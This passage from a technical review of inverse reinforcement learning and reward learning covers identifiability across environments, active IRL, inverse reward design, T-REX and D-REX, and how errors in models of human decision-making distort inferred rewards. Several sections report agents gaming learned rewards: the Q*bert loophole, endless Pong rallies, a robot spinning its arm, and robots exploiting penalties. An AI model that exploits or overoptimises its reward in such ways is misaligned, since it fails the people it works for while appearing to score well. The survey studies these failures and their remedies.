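Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) worked out when two environments are enough in general. They assume that the demonstrator's actions are somewhat random in a known way, and that the observer knows the probability of every action exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition as

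rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of situations. P⁰ and P¹ are tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, with one row for each combination of situation and action and one column for each next situation. E is a table of the same shape that marks the situation each row starts from. The columns of E − γP⁰ are the basic changes to the reward that behaviour in the first environment can't reveal, and the columns of E − γP¹ are the corresponding changes for the second.

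The two tables together have 2|S| columns, and the rank is the number of independent ones. The columns always have at least one dependence, because an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the same constant has been added to the reward at every step. If that is the only dependence, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. In a task that never ends, this constant does not affect which policies are better, because it changes every policy's total equally.

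### When two environments are too alike

The rank condition either holds or fails, but real data are never exact, so the observer may be unable to identify the reward even when the condition holds. Suppose the observer watches Ann at 50% and at 51%. The condition holds because the two equations still have only one solution. But Ann's reward gives averages of 5 and 5.1, and Ben's gives 5 and 4.9. An observer whose estimates could be off by 0.2 can't rule out that Ann has Ben's preferences, and a machine that acted on Ben's preferences at 90% would choose the opposite of what Ann would.

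Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give such an example with two situations, a good one worth 1 point per step and a bad one worth 0. In the first environment, every action leads to the bad situation 75% of the time, so the demonstrator has no reason to prefer any action. In the second, every action leads to the bad situation 25% of the time, except that one action taken in the bad situation raises this probability by a small amount β. The learner infers the true reward with its sign reversed. This reward fits the demonstrator's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, and the rank condition holds for every β above zero.

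With β = 0.01, the second demonstrator would choose the special action about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. Reliably telling these apart would take more than 100,000 observed choices. Both rewards depend only on the state, so requiring a state-only reward doesn't help distinguish them either.

The learner then uses the reversed reward in a third environment, where a machine in the bad situation can either stay or move to the good one for ever. It stays on about 96% of steps. Averaged over the two possible starting points, it loses 4.8 points of the roughly 16 available, a total that includes the bonus for random behaviour. (The formula printed in the paper describes a slightly different third environment, but the loss it reports belongs to this one.)

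Their remedy is to measure how different the two environments are. The changes that behaviour leaves undetected in an environment form a flat space, like a line or a plane, and two such spaces meet at certain angles, called principal angles. The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If each demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

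ε = ε̂ / (c × sin²(θ₂/2))

where c depends on the problem and on how random the demonstrators are. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes the bound about 90 times larger.

The environments need to differ in what people's choices reveal, and they can look very different without doing so. An environment that sends people to the bad situation at a fixed rate of 75% has very different dynamics from one that does so at a fixed rate of 25%, but both leave exactly the same changes undetected. Likewise, if the commuter's bridge jammed on half of all mornings, an observer would still learn only the sum of her dislike of tolls and her liking for the view.

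Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers approximately to new dynamics if the largest principal angle between the old and new environments is small. This angle is always small when the two environments' transition probabilities are close enough, as in the gamble whose odds moved only from 50% to 51%.

In simulations, wind blew two demonstrators off course on a grid, one to the north and the other to the east. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned rewards then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one where the actions had swapped meanings. The guarantees are far too cautious to use as numerical estimates. For the usual kind of randomness, with two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 1 point, one factor in the bound is already about 2 trillion. The guarantees are more useful for deciding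 where to collect demonstrations.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A robotics laboratory can cheaply change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration from a fixed list. Their method has two phases:

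1. In the warm-up, the demonstrator performs in each environment in turn until the reward estimate is roughly right.
2. After that, the learner calculates how strongly the best behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least well.

In the gamble, moving points from one room to the other doesn't change behaviour at even odds, so another demonstration there would be useless. It changes behaviour at 90% a lot, so the learner would choose a demonstration there.

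Villin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest loss in any environment on the list. After the warm-up, this bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on how many environments there are. If the learner kept cycling through the environments, the bound would grow with the length of the list, because the learner would keep visiting environments that reveal nothing new about the reward.

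They tested this with simulated demonstrators in randomly generated environments. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, and the researchers measured its largest loss across 1,000 environments it had never seen. In one set of tests, the ten training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree. In the other, some were close to the rest and some were outliers. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100:

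| What the learner used | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, environments chosen after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Reward, environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied actions, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Here, a reward learned in one environment did worse than actions copied from one environment, even though people often justify learning a reward instead of copying actions by saying that rewards transfer. Presumably the machine was optimising parts of the reward that the demonstrations did not determine, and copied actions don't depend on those parts. Learning a reward clearly helped when the demonstrations came from several well-chosen environments. GAIL's poor result is unsurprising, since its reward is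 only a temporary training signal.

The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 mazes with randomly placed walls. When the learner chose mazes from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. But this fivefold reduction came from the version without a warm-up, which the proofs don't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. A demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

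Two errors remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects. One occurs if the new environment depends on a part of the reward that no environment on the list could reveal, and only a better list of environments can reduce this error.

The other arises if the demonstrators are mistaken. Villin and colleagues consider people who are slightly wrong about the goal, or who act more or less randomly than the learner assumes. The bound on the learner's loss grows in proportion to the demonstrators' loss. For a wrong assumption about randomness, this extra term grows with the square of the error, so an assumption that is 50% off can add about 25 times as much loss as one that is 10% off. The result holds only if a single reward, close to the true one, explains the person's behaviour in every environment. A commuter who has never heard of the bridge doesn't meet this condition, because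 the only reward that would explain her trips both with and without a toll includes a strong liking for the view, which she may not have.

### Rewards that designers write themselves

Hand-written rewards have the same problem, because designers also test them in a limited set of environments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her reward works well in tests on lawns and dirt paths, but when the robot encounters lava, which she never thought about, it drives through it.

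Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and only for the environment she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

There was no lava in training, so rewards that punish it, ignore it or favour it would all have produced the same behaviour. The robot should therefore consider them equally likely, even though Alice wrote down the one that ignores lava. In practice, the robot can work out how it would have behaved in training under her reward, treat that behaviour as Alice's demonstration, and run ordinary IRL on it.

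Whether uncertainty keeps the robot safe depends on how it plans. Suppose each step loses the robot 1 point and the direct route takes 4 steps, one of them across lava, while a detour takes 8. The robot thinks crossing lava could be worth anything from −10 to 10 points. If it plans with the average, lava counts as 0 and the direct route wins by 4 points, as it did under Alice's original reward. If it plans for the worst case, the direct route scores −14 and the detour −8, so it takes the detour.

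In simulation, robots that reasoned this way and planned for the worst case crossed lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method also helped when two sensors that had always given matching readings in training began to differ, with one identifying lava as the target. The robot then went to the target that both sensors identified. Both kinds of robot did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots went wrong whenever the classifier labelled lava as the target. The worst-case planners had a harder inference to make, because they had to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels using a reward based on the raw measurements, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

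A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things it hasn't seen before, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. They modelled designers' mistakes as random and didn't test the method with real designers, who may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then infers a common reward from them. This resembles observing a demonstrator under several dynamics, except that each observation is a written reward. The method made the designers' work easier and gave better results overall.

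### Training a fresh agent

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. In the standard method of learning from comparisons, an agent produces the behaviours that people compare and trains on the reward while the reward is still changing. Researchers usually judge the reward by how well this agent performs. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

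McKinney and colleagues ran one test in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The learner received 2,000 comparisons. When the first agent trained longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but new agents trained on the finished reward performed worse. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent produces mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons contain little about the clumsy behaviour new agents start with. The reward then gives a new agent poor guidance on how to improve.

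A smaller test shows the problem more directly. An agent moves on a grid of two rooms joined by a narrow gap and earns points for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely left that room, so the data included little about the outer room, and the neural network gave some squares there very high scores by accident. Some new agents did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, with totals near zero. Averaging the scores of five separately trained networks lowered these accidental high scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first.

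In McKinney and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward was wrong because the first agent had determined which behaviours the comparisons covered. Misspecification can't explain the failures, because a computer generated the comparisons using exactly the formula that the learner assumed. Ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data can't explain them either. The problem isn't universal. On a third task, a small empty grid, training the first agent for longer didn't harm new agents in this way, even though the learned reward drifted further from the true one.

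Some researchers conclude that a method has learned a policy rather than a reward if its reward can't train a new agent. This may be fine for someone who needs only adequate behaviour in the training environment, because they can keep the first agent and discard the reward. It matters to anyone who later wants to train another agent with a better algorithm or a larger network.

A more recent test had better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed reward and repairs it using feedback. New agents trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance fell when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used during the repair had, an instance of overoptimisation. The paper recommends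 training new agents for the same number of steps as were used to repair the reward, so anyone who shares a repaired reward should also state how long it is safe to train on it.

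## Doing better than the people who gave the demonstrations

A machine trained on a learned reward may drive no better than the person it learned from, even if the reward works in new environments and trains new agents reliably. Christiano argued that perfect prediction only produces a mimic, so doing better requires identifying which of the person's actions are mistakes. But some improvements don't require this. For example, a trip that is both faster and safer is better however the driver weighs speed against safety.

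### Improvements under any weights

Syed and Schapire turned this observation into an algorithm in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). Like Abbeel and Ng, they assume the true reward is a weighted sum of features. They also assume the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. The designer can then define every feature so that more is better, so no weight is negative. The weights add up to 1.

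They treat the problem as a game. One player chooses a policy, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make this policy look worst next to the demonstrator. The algorithm looks for the policy that does best against such an opponent:

choose π to maximise min over w of (w · μ(π) − w · μ_E)

Suppose a demonstrator scores 0.5 on speed and 0.4 on safety, and that a machine could follow either of two other policies:

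| Policy | Speed | Safety | Gain if only speed matters | Gain if only safety matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

For any other weights, the gain lies between the last two columns. The balanced policy therefore gains at least 0.1 whatever the driver cares about. If speed has weight w, the fast policy gains 0.4w − 0.1(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.1, so it beats the demonstrator only if w is above 0.2. The game selects the balanced policy. A driver whose weight on speed is above 0.5 would gain more from the fast policy, but a machine can't safely choose it without learning something about the weights.

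Syed and Schapire prove that the guaranteed gain is never negative. By a classic theorem of game theory, the result of such a game is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The other player can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

To find the policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, and repeats. At the end, it randomly picks one of the policies it has found. With k features, the number of rounds it needs grows with log k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k.

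In a driving simulator, one demonstrator drove at top speed without caring about collisions, and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced both the speed and the collisions, while Syed and Schapire's kept the speed but had only 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Syed and Schapire's algorithm learned from this driver to drive at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road. It learned the same behaviour with no demonstrator, so the improvement must have come from the information the designers had given it about the features.

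The second driver wanted to hit cars, so by that driver's own standards this was no improvement. The algorithm departed from the driver's behaviour because the designers had declared collisions to be bad. This declaration is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it rules out the negated reward, which behaviour alone can't rule out. Designers who aren't sure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. But Syed and Schapire show that if they do this for every feature, the guaranteed gain falls to zero and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the demonstrator. This is because any extra speed, for example, then also counts as a loss of slowness, and the opponent can put all the weight on that loss.

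### How much error a better policy can tolerate

To choose the fast policy, a machine needs a reward that is roughly right about the trade-off between speed and safety. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out how accurate it must be. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most e in any situation. By the same reasoning as for features missing from Abbeel and Ng's list, the policy that is best by the learned reward falls short of the truly best one by at most 2e/(1 − γ). The machine is therefore certain to beat the demonstrator if

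best possible value − demonstrator's value > 2e / (1 − γ)

Brown and colleagues state a slightly stricter condition that adds a term for how far the learned policy's feature expectations are from those of the best policy.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100. An error of 0.05 per step can lower the total by up to 10 points. If the best policy scores 100, a machine with such a reward will beat a demonstrator who scores 60, but it might do worse than one who scores 95. The reward can therefore be less accurate when the demonstrator is worse. However, e is the largest error in any situation, including those no demonstrator reached, and a policy that outperforms all the demonstrators will probably spend much of its time in such situations.

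### Extrapolating from a ranking

Most IRL algorithms look for a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal, so they treat a clumsy demonstrator's clumsiness as something to aim for. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced, looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. It needs a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and all of them may be poor. A neural network assigns a reward to each situation. Write Ĝ(x) for the total that the network gives to demonstration x. Training minimises

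− Σ log [exp(Ĝ(y)) / (exp(Ĝ(x)) + exp(Ĝ(y)))]

where the sum runs over pairs in which y ranks above x. The fraction is the standard formula for noisy comparisons with β = 1, so the training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible. A reward of zero everywhere would give every pair even odds, so any ranking in which one demonstration beats another counts against it. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximises the learned reward.

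The method assumes that whatever separates bad demonstrations from mediocre ones also separates good ones from better ones. Suppose three learner drivers travel at 20, 30 and 40 miles per hour on a road where 50 is ideal, and an instructor ranks faster drivers higher. "Faster is better" and "closer to 50 is better" both explain the ranking. Optimising either reward will at first produce a policy that outperforms the learners, but a car that maximises speed will keep accelerating past 50.

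The researchers tested T-REX on Atari video games. For each game, they used 12 demonstrations from a partly trained agent, ranked by true score, and hid the score display from the network. They cut the demonstrations into short pieces to get thousands of training pairs.

A follow-up method, D-REX, does without the ranking. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, then makes this policy act at random some of the time, for example on 25%, 50% or 75% of steps. Behaviour with more random actions should be worse, so D-REX ranks it lower and passes the ranking to T-REX. The table compares the scores of both methods with their best demonstrations, which were different for the two methods:

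| Task | Best demonstration | T-REX | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

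T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. D-REX also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner. T-REX outperformed the demonstrations on both robots too, but on a four-legged robot it did worse than one of the two sets of demonstrations.

Each score is the best of three training runs, which makes the methods look somewhat more reliable than they are. Someone who didn't know the true score would have trouble picking that run. A high score also doesn't show that the learned reward was accurate. In Q*bert, T-REX's reward matched the true score poorly on new behaviour, but the agent found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy off the edge. D-REX's agent exploited a known loophole in the same game that gives nearly unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX learned to favour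 long games with no clear winner.

Data from real people is a harder test for T-REX. When paid workers compared pairs of demonstrations, their judgements agreed with the true scores only 63 to 88% of the time, depending on the game. Trained on those judgements, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. When human novices gave the demonstrations, which were then ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

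The researchers also ranked demonstrations by when the partly trained agent had produced them, assuming that a learner improves with time. On most of the robot tasks, this worked about as well as the true ranking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that steady improvement doesn't generally reveal the sizes of the rewards, so T-REX's success in these tests must depend partly on the tasks and on how its neural network generalises.

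D-REX can correct random slips but not consistent mistakes. Suppose the commuter doesn't care about tolls or rivers and has never heard of the bridge. Random actions would sometimes send a copy of her over the bridge, and D-REX would rank those mornings below her usual ones, although they are 10 points better. If she ranked the trips herself after trying both roads, she could correct the mistake.

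### Judging what one cannot do

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't produce. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach the simulated hopper to do backflips and land upright. Nobody could easily have demonstrated this by controlling the robot's joints, and it's unclear how anyone would have written a reward for it. With 800 comparisons, they taught the two-legged runner to move forward on one leg.

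On eight standard robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved substantially in most Atari games, but they never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. This method is therefore limited by people's ability to judge behaviour rather than their ability to perform it.

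Some learned rewards were better for training than the true ones. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent rarely overtakes another car by accident, so at first it gets little guidance from the score. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements beat one trained on the score. A designer who wants a good policy may therefore choose a reward that differs from the true one, as long as the best behaviour stays the same.

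*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found that this kind of help can also backfire. Human judges favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Agents then got stuck repeating useless behaviour that the learned reward scored highly, instead of exploring further. In most games, agents learned about as well from people as from a computer that compared clips by their true score. But human feedback was clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beam Rider.

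Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations, and their agents outperformed the human demonstrator in two of nine games. One was Enduro, which the demonstrator played relatively badly. In some experiments, the system automatically labelled the demonstrator's clips as better than the agent's early ones. This improved performance in games that are hard to explore but reduced it in Breakout, where the demonstrator never used the tactic of sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

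### When the agent leaves the comparisons behind

Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons only at the start of training could lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues later tested this more systematically by freezing the reward from a successful run and training a new agent on it. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agent did much worse than the original. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its true score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the learned reward overrated.

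When people kept giving feedback during training, they could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation. This is good evidence for continued feedback in games where mistakes are visible in a clip of under two seconds, but people can't correct an exploit they don't recognise.

One might hope to detect a bad reward in advance by testing it on comparisons that it hasn't seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that this isn't enough. A computer gave them more than 52,000 comparisons based on the true reward, covering behaviour that ranged from expert to random. They trained a reward on these comparisons, trained a simulated robot on the reward, and counted how often the robot succeeded:

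| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot made the same mistake as the car that keeps accelerating. In successful trials, it moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front, and few if any trials went behind the head. A reward for moving the spoon further back therefore predicted nearly all the comparisons as well as a reward for moving it closer to the mouth did. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the mouth and sometimes past it, behind the patient's head. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the two rewards differ only in places that the trials rarely reached.

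The training had succeeded in producing behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. This scored 45 points under the learned reward, compared with 3 for the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward. High joint speeds had been slightly more common in high-scoring situations. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint speeds and other irrelevant measurements from the network's input, the robot performed much better. Removing irrelevant measurements didn't fix the feeding task, where the misleading measurement was the position of the spoon, which is relevant to the task.

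Missing information also hurt performance. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. A learner may therefore need more information to infer the right reward than to act well on it.

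Errors in the comparisons made the policies much worse, but the learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons hardly changed and sometimes rose. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from behaviour in the data, but this made its performance even worse because the robot exploited the penalty too.

These experiments used small networks and fixed sets of comparisons, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiments do show that a learned reward that accurately predicts comparisons between behaviours like the demonstrators' can't be relied on to produce better behaviour than theirs. The same difficulty arises for the reward models used to train language models.

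A natural response is to choose comparisons that reduce the remaining uncertainty. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) first identifies which features a person's teaching has left unclear, then asks the person to compare behaviours that differ in those features. In the speed and safety example, a correct answer to a single comparison between the balanced and fast policies would show whether the weight on speed is above or below 0.5.

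### Demonstrators of uneven skill

Recent work tries to make better use of large collections of demonstrations from people whose skill varies. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, treat each person's data as a mixture of one optimal policy and one poor policy that everybody shares:

data from person i = αᵢ × optimal behaviour + (1 − αᵢ) × poor behaviour

The share αᵢ is the person's skill, which the algorithm isn't given. A neural network is trained to predict who produced each action. If some actions come mostly from one group of people and the rest mostly from another, the algorithm can separate the two kinds of behaviour and estimate everyone's skill. It then computes a reward for training from the probability that an action came from the optimal policy.

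The data can't show which of the two kinds of behaviour is optimal, because swapping them and replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ explains the data equally well. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner with a negated reward. Here, an expert can identify the optimal behaviour by labelling a single example correctly, but only because the model allows just two possibilities.

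In simulated control tasks, Pan and colleagues' method did about as well as methods that learned only from the optimal part of the data, even when only 5 to 15% of each person's behaviour was optimal. This means it can do far better than the typical demonstrator. But its reward measures how much an action resembles the best behaviour in the data, so it does not reward a machine for finding anything better.

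Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid any assumption about how people make mistakes. Someone only has to declare, for each demonstrator k, a limit εₖ on how far that person falls short of the best policy. The method keeps every reward r that satisfies

best value under r − demonstrator k's value under r ≤ εₖ, for every k

Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set of rewards. If the limits are correct, the true reward always stays in it.

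Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about whether the remaining rewards favour the truly best policy. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy. The other applies even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour. Specifically, for every reward that seriously underrates the best policy, some demonstrator must have a nearly exact limit that excludes it.

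This coverage condition is demanding. Suppose two drivers each pass two forks, and at each fork one road is 1 point better than the other. One driver takes the better road only at the first fork and the other only at the second, so each loses 1 point. If we declare a limit of 1 point on each driver's loss, the negated reward also fits, because each driver loses 1 point under it too. But the best policy under the negated reward is to take the worse road at both forks. Adding a third driver who nearly always takes the better road, with a limit of 0.2 points, would exclude the negated reward.

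When the guarantees apply, they can be stronger than those of older methods. Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which a mixture of demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to the best policy, while maximum entropy IRL and T-REX-style ranking still learn rewards that clearly underrate it. Ranking methods also can't use demonstrators who are equally good overall but skilled at different things.

To test this, Kim and colleagues simulated a grid with 20 portals that transport an agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the learned reward. With one demonstrator, the shortfall was 0.39 for their method and 0.56 for maximum entropy IRL. With 20 demonstrators, it was 0.04 and 0.55. Their method probably worked because all the demonstrators were heading for the same corner.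 A reward for reaching that corner explains all their trips, and a planner that knows every portal can then find a better route than any demonstrator took.

A useless reward that is the same everywhere would also have a shortfall of zero. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues look among the rewards that fit and choose the one under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately poor policy by the widest margin. This doesn't help with the two drivers if the poor policy picks roads at random, because the drivers together also take each road half the time.

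They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools, using five demonstrators who could each use only one tool correctly. The learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance, because it learned from data in which most of the tool calls were wrong.

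The method's main weakness is that someone has to know the limits. The commuter who has never heard of the bridge, and who cares about neither tolls nor the river, loses 10 points every morning. If we assume that she loses nothing, we infer that her dislike of tolls and her liking for the view add up to at least 10 points, which is false. If we allow for a loss of 10, we infer only that they add up to at least zero, which is true but doesn't show whether she would be better off on the bridge. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, but checking whether a machine performs better than its demonstrators also requires some knowledge of what they value.

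## How far errors about human decision-making distort the inferred reward

A learner that allows for every possible mistake learns almost nothing from behaviour, so in practice a learner has to assume some account of how people choose, and that account will be at least slightly wrong. Researchers could expect the inferred reward to improve as they improved the account if slight errors in the account always caused only slight errors in the reward, but not if a slight error can make the reward completely wrong.

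### A task left until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans applied IRL to an invented procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, which loses her 1 point, or relaxes. Working earns her a later reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day's delay, and the learner has to infer R. A rational person would write the paper on day 1 or not at all, but Alice writes it on day 9.

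Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. People who discount hyperbolically care much more about today than tomorrow, but only a little more about day 8 than day 9. Suppose that R is 2.5, that it arrives the day after she works, and that anything d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so each morning before day 9 she plans to work the next day. On day 9 the only alternative is to miss the deadline, which is worth 0, so she works.

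Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random slips, and estimated how often she slipped. After six days it was very confident that she valued the paper less than the effort of writing it. When she finished on day 9, it attributed her whole record to a high rate of slips, and its estimate of R returned almost to where it had started. The other learner allowed that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, and it never became confident that she didn't care.

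An observer who used the first learner and stopped watching after day 6 would have confidently reached a wrong conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most available data cover similarly short periods, because online services usually record many people briefly and miss what they do offline. For example, a log might show a student reading course notes but not the exam she was preparing for.

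Long plans also make predictive accuracy a poor check on the learner. When someone does 99 days of dull work to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that they enjoy dull work can predict their behavior better than a slightly flawed version of the right explanation. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one about day 100. This seems sensible, but it requires knowing which predictions those are.

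A learner can also be wrong about what people know or can do. It may infer that someone who keeps forgetting their password wants to reset it, or that someone who can't take a certain action strongly prefers not to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a finding by Freedman, Shah and Dragan that wrong assumptions about a person's options can be catastrophic.

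### Random slips and steady mistakes

More data will correct for some of these errors but not others. Suppose the commuter believes the toll bridge takes 28 minutes when it averages 20, and that her dislike of tolls and her liking for the view add up to 7 points. The bridge is then 3 points better for her, but she acts as if the river road were 5 points better. If she is noisily optimal with β = 0.2, she takes the bridge on about 27% of mornings.

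Her slips make the observer's estimate imprecise, but the typical error due to chance shrinks from about 1.1 points after 100 mornings to 0.1 points after 10,000. Her false belief makes the estimate settle on a 5-point lead for the river road, so more data only makes the observer surer of the wrong answer. Biases that many paid raters share also cause a lasting error, and hiring more raters won't remove it.

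Even random slips can mislead a learner that underestimates how common they are. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues simulated people who gave feedback about routes on small grids. Some learners assumed that β was 1. Others first estimated β from each person's feedback on four rewards the learner already knew, with five pieces of feedback per reward. Every learner then inferred an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the learners that had estimated β did much better than those that assumed it was 1, and almost as well as learners that knew the true β.

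Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone makes a choice that scores 5 points below the best option under the true reward. A learner that assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, under that reward, so a single slip is strong evidence against the true reward. With β = 0.2 the limit is e⁻¹, or 37%, and the slip is much weaker evidence. If the person never slips, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. They also found that when people choose very badly, comparisons between two behaviours are more informative than demonstrations.

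Estimating β also improved learning from people with systematic biases, presumably because it kept the learner from drawing overly strong conclusions from their choices. But a lower β is only a partial remedy. The first learner in Alice's case treated her as erratic, so it avoided a confident mistake but learned almost nothing about what she wanted.

### Whether small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how error in the behavioural model affects error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives a person's actions the right probabilities and grows as the probabilities get worse.

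The first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and to any assumed model of human decision-making and any set of demonstrations. It shows that a person could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, and be most likely to take the demonstrated actions, yet have a reward very far from the inferred one.

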